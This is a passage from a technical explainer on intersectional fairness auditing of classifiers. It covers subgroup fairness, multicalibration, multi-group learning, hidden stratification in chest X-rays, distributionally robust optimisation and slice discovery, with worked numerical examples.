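The probability in the bound is over random pairs of people with the same classification, not over repeated samples, and the bound compares the groups the two people belong to. A group that makes up 2% of these people appears in only about 4% of pairs, so a bound that holds for 95% of pairs can fail whenever that group is compared with another.

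Molina and Loiseau also suggest using their measures of dependence in practice to find the most strongly related attributes and treat them as one. An auditor with ten attributes might find that race and sex need to be analysed together while the others can stay separate. Combining attributes this way usually improved the approximation in their experiments, and it focuses scarce data on the intersections that single-attribute rates describe worst.

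### Leaving small groups unresolved

Uncertainty about a small group can exceed the gap being measured. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) therefore proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If a group's TPR is 12 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from 3 to 21 points, the gap counts as 3. If the TPR is 20 points lower but the interval runs from −5 to 45, the gap counts as 0 because the interval includes zero.

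The paper applies the same idea to training. Its method penalises the model for gaps that the data support and mostly ignores the others. In the German credit data, which had about 16 training examples per intersection, hardly any gap in true positive rate could be statistically certified. The method kept the model's log loss, a measure of how bad its probabilities are, at about 0.53 for most of the penalty strengths tested. Without the evidence requirement, log loss reached 0.69, the same as giving everyone a score of 50%, so the model lost all its predictive value to remove gaps that may have been noise.

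A real gap in a small group can also count as zero. The paper acknowledges that such a gap can remain uncertified, in which case its method does not apply the correction. An organisation that gathers little data about a minority would then have little reason to improve its treatment of it.

Averaging the summary score over all groups makes this worse. One certified excess of 4 points among 4 groups gives an average of 1 point. Adding 36 tiny groups that nobody can assess lowers the average to 0.1, although no one's treatment has changed. An auditor should therefore leave out of the average any group whose interval is too wide to pass or fail a tolerance, and list it separately as unresolved, along with how much more data it would need.

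### Where to stop dividing

Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of intersections, so ten attributes produce 1,024. If an auditor keeps dividing until every group contains one person, each group's error rate is either 0% or 100%, and every imperfect classifier fails the test of equal error rates. Critics can fairly object that there is no obvious place to stop between the two sexes and single individuals. Either side could choose the stopping point that suits it, with a company stopping just before its worst result or an opponent continuing until some group's error rate looked bad.

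Kearns and colleagues reply that an audit should cover only groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from protected attributes. An auditor with a large enough sample can then check all of these groups at once, and such a rule usually can't pick out the set of people whom the classifier happened to get wrong. This solves the statistical problem, but how fine the groups can be now depends on the size of the data set. A hospital with twice as many records can check finer groups, though its patients have no greater moral claim to fair treatment.

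Molina and Loiseau consider accepting that a fairness guarantee will not cover everyone. They suggest that a system that discriminates against one person in a thousand might still count as fair to an extent, and that its operator might be able to compensate the few people affected. This is reasonable if those people are scattered across groups, but much less so if they all belong to one small minority, a pattern that intersectional audits are meant to detect.

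Testers can also choose intersections they have a specific reason to check. The plaintiffs in the case Crenshaw discussed were Black women with a specific complaint about how one employer had treated them, and she didn't argue that courts should examine every possible combination of attributes. History, law or earlier tests can supply similar reasons. After *Gender Shades*, for example, anyone testing face recognition had good reason to check the results for Black women.

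Auditors who don't check intersections still have to decide how finely to divide each attribute. The police test's "Asian" category combined people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so its results can't show whether the software works equally well for all of them. An auditor who announces the groups and the reasons for choosing them before seeing the results can prevent either side from choosing the level of detail that suits it. But an auditor guided only by earlier findings might have checked Black women and overlooked Asian men, who had the second-highest FPR at a threshold of 0.80.

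## Checking and training for many overlapping groups

If the data record race, sex, age and disability, an auditor can use a computer to search their combinations for the group that the classifier treats worst, without choosing in advance which groups to check. These groups overlap. For example, a 60-year-old Black woman belongs to "women", "Black women", "Black people over 50" and many others. In 2017, two teams independently built fairness criteria on this idea. Subgroup fairness limits differences in error rates or acceptance rates, and multicalibration applies to scores.

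### Weighting each gap by group size

Kearns and colleagues, who described the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, proposed subgroup fairness as the remedy. They start with a family *G* of groups, such as all those that some combination of protected attributes can describe. A classifier satisfies the criterion for false positives if, for every group *g* in *G*,

(share of all people who are in *g* and have a negative outcome) × |FPR in *g* − overall FPR| ≤ γ.

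The same approach works for the false negative rate and for statistical parity. For statistical parity, the weight is the group's share of the population.

The product on the left is the number of extra (or missing) false positives in the group, compared with what it would have at the overall rate, divided by the size of the whole population. If γ is 0.005 and there are 100,000 people, each group may have up to 500 more or 500 fewer false positives than expected. For a large group, that is a small gap in rates, but for a small group it can be enormous:

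| Members with a negative outcome, as a share of everyone | Largest FPR gap allowed when γ is 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | Any gap |

Kearns and colleagues weight the gaps because nobody can measure error rates reliably in tiny groups. But the weighting also allows gaps much larger than sampling error can explain. In a data set of 100,000 people, the false positive rate measured for a group with 1,000 negatives has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. A 50-point gap would certainly be real, but the classifier would still pass. Anyone who adopts the criterion should therefore choose γ with the smallest protected minority in mind, or check that minority separately.

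In return, the weighting lets an auditor check a huge number of groups with a manageable amount of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersections, and by a standard conservative calculation, about 53,000 records are enough to estimate every weighted gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Twenty attributes define more than a million intersections but require only about 88,000 records.

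### Finding the worst group is a prediction problem

With enough attributes, there are too many groups for a computer to check one at a time, so it needs a faster way to find the one with the largest weighted gap. Suppose the overall FPR is 20% and the auditor wants to find a group with too many false positives. The auditor gives a group 0.8 points for each false positive and −0.2 for each true negative. The group's weighted gap is its total score divided by the size of the whole population. For example, a group with 50 false positives and 50 true negatives scores 50 · 0.8 − 50 · 0.2 = 30. In a population of 10,000, its weighted gap is 0.003. This equals the share of the population that is in the group and has a negative outcome, 1%, times the 30-point difference between the group's FPR and the overall FPR.

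The best group therefore includes as many false positives and as few true negatives as possible. Finding it is an ordinary classification task, in which the auditor predicts the classifier's mistakes from people's protected attributes. If nobody can predict these mistakes better than by guessing, no group in the family has a large weighted gap. The auditor needs only each person's protected attributes, outcome and classification, so a company can keep its other data secret.

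In the gerrymandering example, the classifier accepts half of all people, so always guessing "accepted" is right half the time. The rule "Black men are accepted and everyone else is rejected" is right 75% of the time, because it is wrong only for white women. Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points above average, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. When a classifier accepts half of all people, a rule's accuracy is always 50% plus twice the weighted gap of the group it selects, so the most accurate rule selects the group with the largest weighted gap.

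This connection also shows that auditing can be very hard. Agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule that beats guessing when no rule in the allowed family is perfect. Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe that no fast method can do this for every data set, even when the rules are as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. A fast auditor that worked on every data set would be such a method, because one could present any data set's labels as a classifier's decisions and use the auditor to find the rule. Kearns and colleagues therefore conclude that no such auditor can exist.

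The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the data sets on which every fast method fails may look nothing like records of loans or arrests. Logistic regression and boosting regularly find good rules in real data even though the general problem is hard. Any method that learns well on a particular data set can also audit a classifier on that data set. If the audit finds a group with a large gap, anyone can check it, but if it finds none, the method may just not have been good enough.

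In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) compare the regression-based search of Kearns and colleagues with a solver that systematically rules out possibilities and, given enough time, can prove that it has found the worst group. They ran both on five tasks from Californian census data, treating people's true outcomes as the decisions to audit. When a group could be any set of people selected by a weighted sum of protected attributes, the solver consistently found larger gaps, even when it ran for only five minutes. An audit that uses the faster regression-based search can therefore miss a gap that should make a classifier fail.

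### The game between Learner and Auditor

A developer can also use the search during training. The game by Agarwal and colleagues, described in the section on training, keeps a price for every limit, which is impossible with millions of groups. Kearns and colleagues replace the list of prices with a second player, the Auditor, who names one group at a time:

1. The Learner trains an ordinary classifier.
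2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, the Auditor attaches a penalty to it.
3. The Learner trains a new classifier that minimises its errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
4. The Auditor examines an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far and names the group with the largest gap in that mixture.
5. The players repeat steps 3 and 4, and the final result is the mixture.

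A penalty changes the Learner's loss for each false positive. Suppose the Auditor first names group 1, which contains 10% of the negatives and has too high an FPR, and sets the penalty at 10. A false positive in that group now has a loss of 1 + 10 · (1 − 0.1) = 10, while one outside it has a loss of 1 − 10 · 0.1 = 0. A false negative still has a loss of 1. In the next round, the Auditor moves the penalty to group 2, which overlaps with group 1, contains 20% of the negatives and also has too high an FPR. Each group's penalty now averages 5 over the two rounds.

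| Person with a negative outcome | Cost of a false positive after group 1 is named | Cost after group 2 is named |
|---|---|---|
| In both groups | 10 | 9.5 |
| In group 1 only | 10 | 4.5 |
| In group 2 only | 0 | 4.5 |
| In neither group | 0 | −0.5 |

The negative cost rewards the Learner for misclassifying people outside both groups, because their false positives raise the overall rate to which the Auditor compares each group. Levelling down is therefore possible here too. Early rounds also tend to overcorrect because the costs swing so widely, which leaves the Auditor with a gap in the opposite direction.

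Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of the game finds a nearly optimal mixture in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the data. Even so, their formula gives more than 100 million rounds for 2,000 records and a slack of 0.05. The proof also assumes that both players solve their classification tasks perfectly. Their experiments use the simpler version above, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

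### Results on real data

Kearns and colleagues tested the game on records of 1,994 American communities. The classifier used 122 features to predict which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. Eighteen of the features were protected, including the racial make-up of each community and of its police force, and the average income of different racial groups. A group was any set of communities that a weighted sum of these 18 features could pick out.

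Most runs stabilized within 8,000 rounds. Without a fairness constraint, the error was about 12% and the largest weighted gap was about 0.025. With no measurable gap, the error was about 21%. Always predicting "less crime" gives an error of 30%, so removing the gap roughly halved the improvement over that simple guess.

A compromise between accuracy and fairness raised the error much less. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) found that allowing the error on the same data to rise from 12% to 16% cut the largest weighted gap from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a group whose negatives make up 10% of all communities, this means the gap fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

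This follow-up study covered three more data sets and tested whether equalising the FPR for each protected attribute separately was enough to protect subgroups. It nearly was for law students, but large subgroup gaps remained in the other three data sets. With the records of 396 school pupils, for example, the game removed the measured gap and raised the error by 2 points, whereas constraining each attribute separately never brought the gap below 0.002 and raised the error by more than 3 points.

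The game didn't always converge. On income data, the error and the gap were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. But the rounds produced many classifiers with different combinations of error and fairness, so a developer could still choose one that worked well.

Because the Auditor's search can miss groups, the researchers also ran an exhaustive check on the crime data. They treated only the percentages of white and Black residents as protected attributes, which left 400 groups to examine. At the start, 61% of these groups had a weighted gap above 0.02, and mostly white communities had the higher FPR. The disparity had reversed by the seventh round and again by the thirteenth. After 1,301 rounds, no group had a gap above 0.0028.

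These figures all describe the training data. If the FPR were 10%, a group with half of the low-crime communities would have a typical sampling error of about 0.003 in its weighted gap in a new sample of the same size. The largest error among many groups would be larger than that. The experiments show that the game can find such classifiers, but not that the gaps would stay this small on new data.

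Němeček and colleagues did test their classifiers on new people. Their solver trains a classifier, finds a group that exceeds the limit, adds a constraint for that group and trains again. It produces a single classifier, so it avoids the random decisions of a mixture. With 10,000 training records per task and a γ of 0.01 in four of the five tasks, the largest gap for groups defined by combinations of attributes was mostly below 1.5 times the limit in the test data, with a modest loss of accuracy.

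One task had 56 million possible groups, yet the solver needed constraints for only about ten groups on average, and never more than 47 in any task. The weighting partly explains this. With a γ of 0.01, a group with fewer than 100 negatives among the 10,000 training records can't exceed the limit, however the classifier treats its members. Most of the 56 million groups must be smaller than that, so the constraint doesn't protect them directly.

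### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group in a large family of groups. For example, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 must have the positive outcome, and the share must also be close to 30% among women with that score, women over 60 with that score, and so on. The family can include groups unrelated to protected attributes, but each group must make up at least a minimum share of the population.

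Their method starts with any score, even 0.5 for everyone. It searches for a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance, shifts those people's scores to the correct average, and searches again. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them have the positive outcome, so the score looks right. But 200 of the 1,000 are women over 60, of whom 90 have the positive outcome. Their score should be 0.45:

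| Women over 60 who scored 0.3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Squared error, 90 positive outcomes | 90 · 0.7² = 44.1 | 90 · 0.55² = 27.2 |
| Squared error, 110 negative outcomes | 110 · 0.3² = 9.9 | 110 · 0.45² = 22.3 |
| Total squared error | 54.0 | 49.5 |

The total falls by 4.5, the number of people corrected times the square of the correction (200 · 0.15²). The other 800 people still have a score of 0.3, but only 26% of them have the positive outcome, so they may need a correction too. The 200 women now have the same score as everyone who was already at 0.45, and this combined set may be miscalibrated in some other group.

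One correction can therefore make another necessary, but the scores can't return to earlier values because every correction lowers their average squared distance from the true probabilities. If everyone starts at 0.5, that distance is at most 0.25. If each correction moves the scores of at least 1% of people by at least 0.05, it lowers the distance by at least 0.01 · 0.05² = 0.000025, so the process must end within 10,000 corrections.

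Unlike most constraints on error rates, these corrections make the predictions more accurate. A developer can apply them to an existing model without reducing its predictive power, except for small losses from rounding.

Finding a miscalibrated group is again an agnostic learning problem, as hard in the worst case as auditing for subgroup fairness. Each correction also depends on the results of earlier ones, so the method can overfit the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the information the method gets from the data, a technique borrowed from privacy protection, so that the corrections also hold for people outside the sample.

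A weaker property, now called multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score in each group match the group's share of positive outcomes. It is easier to achieve but allows arbitrary differences in scores within a group. Suppose 30% of a group have the positive outcome, and a random half of the group get a score of 0.2 while the rest get 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the score is multiaccurate for that group, but about 30% of the people in each half have the positive outcome. Multicalibration rules this out because it also requires the share of positive outcomes to match the score among group members who receive the same score.

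### Calibrated for every group, but with unequal errors

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates between groups with different base rates. It requires calibration within each of those groups, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in city A and 20% in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If a probability above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, both dry days in A are false positives, while B has none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates needn't be a sign of discrimination, because although A's dry days were just as dry as B's, nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry.

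Their higher-stakes example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic disorders shouldn't lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise the FPR, since that would hide a real risk. It also shouldn't give all of them the same high estimate. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences in risk within both populations.

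Like the objection from risk distributions, this argument depends on what information is recorded. Multicalibration can't help people with better prospects if nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest of their group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also say that multicalibration doesn't address data that reflect past injustice. They accept that equalised odds may be justified in such cases as a deliberate correction.

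An organisation can make that correction after multicalibrating the score. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness constraints, the best adjustment depends on only one number per group. With ten overlapping groups, ten numbers would therefore determine the thresholds for all 1,024 possible combinations of memberships. The organisation would still need to know which groups each person belongs to, and the legal objections to group-specific thresholds would still apply.

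### Each group's best achievable error

A third approach asks for neither equal errors nor calibration. Multi-group learning, which Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona proposed in 2021, requires a classifier *h* to do nearly as well in every group as the best available classifier for that group alone:

err(*h*, *g*) ≤ lowest err(*h*′, *g*) among the available classifiers *h*′ + ε.

In the earlier example of minimax fairness, classifier 1 had the lowest error for group A, at 5%, and classifier 2 had the lowest for group B, at 16%. Multi-group learning uses classifier 1 for A and classifier 2 for B. This leaves a gap of 11 points between the groups' error rates, but A's error is 5% instead of the 11% it had under minimax fairness, and B's is no higher.

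With overlapping groups, the developer can't simply choose a classifier for each group, because some people belong to several. Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu gave a simple solution in 2022. The developer starts with the best classifier for everyone and looks for a group in which another available classifier does clearly better. Suppose the current classifier is wrong for 12% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and another would be wrong for only 8%. The developer then adds a rule to the top of a list, saying that the other classifier is used for members of this group. This lowers the overall error by 0.2 percentage points (5% of 4).

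A later rule may cover some of the same people and raise the first group's error again, so the developer must keep checking all the groups. As in multicalibration, each step lowers the overall error, so the process eventually ends.

Multi-group learning never requires levelling down, because raising one group's error can't bring another group's error closer to the lowest that the available classifiers can achieve for it. But it allows any inequality that those classifiers can't reduce. If the recorded features are much less informative about a minority group, a classifier can have a high error rate on that group and still meet the criterion. The resulting rules also depend on group membership, so they face the same legal objections as group-specific thresholds.

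### How much data multicalibration needs

For years, nobody knew how much data multicalibration required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the requirement grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² records, while multicalibration needs about 1/ε³. When converted to the same measure of error, the original method's guarantee needs about 1/ε⁷. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

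| Permitted error ε | Calibration for everyone | Multicalibration, best possible | Multicalibration, original guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

A predictor can satisfy ordinary calibration by giving everyone the overall base rate, and estimating that one proportion to within ε takes only about 1/ε² records. In the hardest cases for multicalibration, the groups require the learner to estimate about 1/ε different probabilities, each to within about ε. Each estimate takes about 1/ε² records, so the total is about 1/ε³.

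Adding groups increases the requirement slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the requirement again grows as 1/ε². This isn't always a practical saving, because the simple method behind it estimates a separate probability for every combination of group memberships, and ten groups can have 1,024 combinations. The best known methods also produce random scores, which raise the same objections as random decisions.

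These bounds weight each group's error by the group's size, as subgroup fairness does. A group with 1% of the population can be off by 5 percentage points and have a weighted error of only 0.0005. To guarantee that such a group is within 5 points, a method using this measure needs an ε of 0.0005 instead of 0.05, which takes a million times as much data by the 1/ε³ formula.

Predicting several related quantities is harder still. A hospital might want to predict how long patients will stay, how much their stays will vary, and how likely very long stays are. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) find that making predictions of *k* ≥ 2 related quantities multicalibrated takes about 1/ε^(*k*+2) records. With an ε of 0.05, that is about 160,000 records for two quantities and 3.2 million for three. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't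 require these extra records, because its probability determines all the other quantities.

### Whether it improves on ordinary training

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration, and it may also provide most of the benefits of multicalibration. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason. If a network's scores were wrong for some simple group, a slightly larger network could include the correction and have a lower loss. A network close to the lowest loss for its size therefore can't have many such errors. The proof assumes unlimited data and computing power for training, which the paper calls highly unrealistic. It also doesn't extend to simple models such as linear ones, which can't represent the corrections.

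According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), Hansen and colleagues found in experiments that for some tasks and families of groups, ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than a method designed for it. One of the ordinary methods was isotonic regression, which adjusts everyone's scores by the same increasing curve. The multicalibration method needs its own share of the data, leaving less to train the original model. It also repeatedly rounds the scores to a limited set of values, which makes useful corrections harder.

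Later evidence from industry is more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The method trains decision trees to correct the original score, with that score as one of the inputs. A tree can then find a pattern such as "women over 60 with scores near 0.3" without anyone defining the group. The process repeats with the corrected score until the loss on held-back data stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce that loss, the method keeps the original score.

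MCGrad is also stricter about small groups than subgroup fairness is. It compares each group's calibration gap with the group's sampling error, so the permitted gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. A group with 1% of the population may have a gap about 10 times as large as the one permitted for the whole population, compared with 100 times under subgroup fairness.

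On 24 of 27 models in live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to everyone's scores. Across more than 120 other models, MCGrad reduced log loss in 89% and improved overall calibration in 86%.

These results are good evidence that MCGrad improves predictions, but weaker evidence for the value of multicalibration itself. Platt scaling uses only the score, while MCGrad also uses people's features, so some of the gain may come from training a second model on more information. The figures from Meta's own systems measure performance over all users, so they don't show how much calibration improved for any demographic group.

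## Groups that nobody listed in advance

Methods that handle many groups search combinations of recorded attributes. A classifier can also fail people who share a trait that nobody recorded or that discrimination law doesn't protect. Sometimes the trait exists only as a pattern in an image or a recording, and nobody has a name for it until they look at the errors.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

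Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that recognises 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images by hand.

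| Pneumothorax | All images | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| PPV | – | 90% | 60% |

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. (The PPV also depends on how common pneumothorax is in each set of images, so the AUC is the better evidence here.)

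One label can cover several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a model can do badly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A demographic audit can miss it. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of collapsed lungs that have been treated with a chest drain and 50% of those that haven't, and 80% of the cases have a drain among both women and men. The TPR is 82% for each sex, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity while missing half of the untreated patients.

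A classifier with very good average results can still do much worse on a group that nobody listed. A network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. But a large gap isn't always important. A classifier for X-rays of bones and joints had an AUC of 0.91 for all abnormalities and 0.76 for degenerative disease, and the researchers doubt that this matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

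Comparing error rates by race can also fail to reveal differences linked to a hidden trait. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities in mammograms, but misses were more common with architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern.

Experts can look for such groups by listing the kinds of case in advance and labelling the test data, but they will find only the groups they think of. Reviewing the errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal unexpected groups but may miss rare cases. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that testing on subsets requires records of which cases belong to each one, and that the US regulator, the FDA, expects such tests before it approves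 a product.

### Why no classifier can treat every group equally

No imperfect classifier can have equal error rates in every possible group, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. The checklist theorem concerns a different limitation, since it varies the criteria and keeps the two groups fixed.

A minimum group size doesn't help much. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of people, a critic can combine them with enough correctly classified people to form a group that makes up 20% of the population. That group's error rate is 25%. In general, if the overall error rate is *e*, the worst group with a share α of the population has an error rate of *e*/α, or 100% if *e* is larger than α. Minimising that figure is the same as minimising the overall error rate, so the requirement adds no protection.

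A more useful restriction is to consider only groups that a rule can pick out from recorded features, without using the outcomes. If two people have identical records but different outcomes, no such rule can select only the one whom the classifier gets wrong. Equal error rates usually remain impossible, because some records are harder to predict from than others. However, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) note in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* that the best possible classifier has the lowest achievable error in all of these groups at once.

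Nobody can check whether a classifier has reached that goal. In a data set with many features, most people's records are unique, so a complicated enough rule can again select exactly the people whom the classifier got wrong. The groups therefore have to be limited further, for example to those defined by simple rules on known attributes.

### Who should choose the groups

We can use statistics to identify which groups are too small or too complicated to test, but not to decide which of the others deserve protection. Groups deserve protection for different reasons. Untreated patients with a collapsed lung matter because a missed diagnosis may kill them, whatever their share of the data. Race and sex matter partly because of past and present discrimination, which can make even a moderate gap in error rates part of a larger wrong.

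Legislators are well placed to judge the second kind of reason, and a list in a statute binds every developer equally. But such lists change slowly and omit clinical details such as whether a patient has a chest drain. For harms that only specialists can assess, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that professional bodies could agree on the kinds of case that developers must report. Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in leaving out the groups on which their models fail.

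People affected by a classifier may notice failures that nobody else has thought of. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a workshop on queer perspectives that identified a conflict of interest when companies run the search for bias in their own systems, and called for affected communities to own the process.

No single party seems able to choose all the groups well. A reasonable arrangement would treat the groups listed in law as a minimum, let specialists add others according to the severity of the harm, and let anyone else add a group by showing evidence that the classifier fails for it. A group's small size would then be a reason to collect more data about it rather than leave it out.

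### Training for the worst-off share

A developer can also try to protect groups without identifying them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, ask the developer only for α, the share of the population in the smallest group worth protecting. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), chooses the model θ that achieves

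min over θ of the largest E_*Q*[loss(θ)] among all *Q* with E_*P*[(*dQ*/*dP* − 1)²] ≤ (1/α − 1)².

*P* is the real population and *Q* is a reweighted version of it, in which each person has the weight *dQ*/*dP*. The weights average 1, and the condition limits how far they can vary from 1. Suppose α is 20%, and all the weight goes to a group that makes up 20% of the population. Each member then has a weight of 5 and everyone else has 0, which makes the left side of the condition 4. The limit is 16, so this reweighting is allowed, and the largest average loss over all allowed reweightings is at least as high as the group's average loss. A model that keeps this largest loss low therefore keeps the average loss low for every group of that size, whoever belongs to it. Because the limit is wider than necessary, the method also guards against reweightings that match no such group.

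The computer doesn't have to search through the reweightings. It can minimise the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η is a cut-off that the developer tunes. People whose loss is below η have no influence, and the square gives the largest losses the most. The loss must be a smooth one, because with a plain count of errors the worst group would again consist of misclassified people.

Hashimoto and colleagues designed the method for services whose users leave when it works badly for them. In their model, the expected number of users from a group in the next round is

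current users × share who stay + newcomers.

If 1,000 users join a group each round, the group settles at 10,000 users when 10% leave each round and at 5,000 when 20% leave. A smaller group has less influence on the next round of training, so its error may rise and drive out more users. In a simulation with two groups that started equal in size and accuracy, ordinary training began to produce poor accuracy for one group after about 300 rounds in most runs. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

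They also tested the method on text autocompletion. Paid online workers retyped tweets in African-American English or Standard American English with help from different models, then said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 70% to 85% and lowered the share for the other group only slightly. If those rates held and the number of newcomers didn't change, the African-American English group would end up twice as large. But the researchers assigned the tweets to the workers, so the experiment didn't test the system on people writing in their own dialect.

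### When the largest losses are mistakes in the data

DRO doesn't distinguish between people for whom the model predicts badly and people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly. Suppose η is 0.5 and the model assigns a 40% probability to the true outcome for a member of a minority group. The log loss is 0.92. For someone else, the model assigns a 95% probability to the true outcome, but a clerk recorded the opposite one, so the log loss is 3.0. DRO subtracts η from each loss and squares the result, so the clerk's mistake counts about 36 times as much as the model's.

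Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers and noisy data weaken the method. They consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, partly because the "minority" it protects may not match any group with a history of disadvantage.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that reduces the influence of isolated errors in the data. A second model, the adversary, uses each person's features and outcome to assign higher weights where it predicts large losses. The main model then trains on the weighted data, and training alternates between the two models. Because the adversary is a simple linear model, it can raise the weights of a recognisable type of person but can't easily single out one wrong record.

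The researchers hid sex and race from both models and used them only to measure the results. This table shows the AUC in the worst-served demographic group:

| Data | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | **0.881** |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | **0.798** |
| COMPAS | **0.674** | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains are small, and on COMPAS both methods did worse than ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to noisy outcomes and the weak link between race and the other data. A linear model could guess race from the features and outcomes with 61% accuracy in COMPAS and 90% in the income data, though about 85% of the people in the income data are white, so always guessing white would do nearly as well. When the researchers reversed some recorded outcomes, both methods got worse. DRO's performance dropped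 sharply once more than 20% of the outcomes were wrong, and the researchers had also set 20% as its minimum group size.

Recent work tries to infer the missing groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains one model to sort people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. The paper proves that the shortfall from using inferred groups instead of real ones depends on how much the data differ between the two. Without demographic records, a developer can't measure that difference. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that developers also need group information to test for equalised odds.

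### Searching for clusters of errors

Another approach looks for similar cases among a trained model's mistakes, without changing the model. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a set of cases with something in common. Most methods represent each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for clusters with many errors.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a doctor comparing the clusters would probably have noticed. The same method found almost nothing in the bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware, for instance, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

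To measure how often such methods succeed, researchers need test cases with known failures. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created 1,235 of them from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they planted a slice on which a model did badly. They did this by making one kind of example rare, giving it many wrong labels, or linking the outcome to an irrelevant feature. A method then proposed slices without being given the planted one. Its score, precision at 10, is the share of the ten most typical members of its best-matching slice that belong to the planted slice.

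Their own method, Domino, uses an embedding that represents images and text together, so it can also describe a slice in words. Every case contained a planted slice, yet Domino found it in only 36% of them, and earlier methods found it in no more than 23%.

Precision at 10 is also a lenient measure. If a planted slice has 500 images, a method can score 100% by finding ten of them. A method that proposes 20 slices is not penalized if 19 are meaningless, although a real auditor would have to investigate all 20.

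Tests from 2025 and 2026 show progress on this score but no agreement on how to judge the methods:

- *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher precision than Domino and two other methods for all three types of planted slice, using 886 public test cases.
- *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard way to evaluate slice discovery. In a small experiment, correcting a model with 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears considerably improved its accuracy on that slice.
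- *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly reports precision, because the share of a slice that a method recovers depends on the rules for matching slices.
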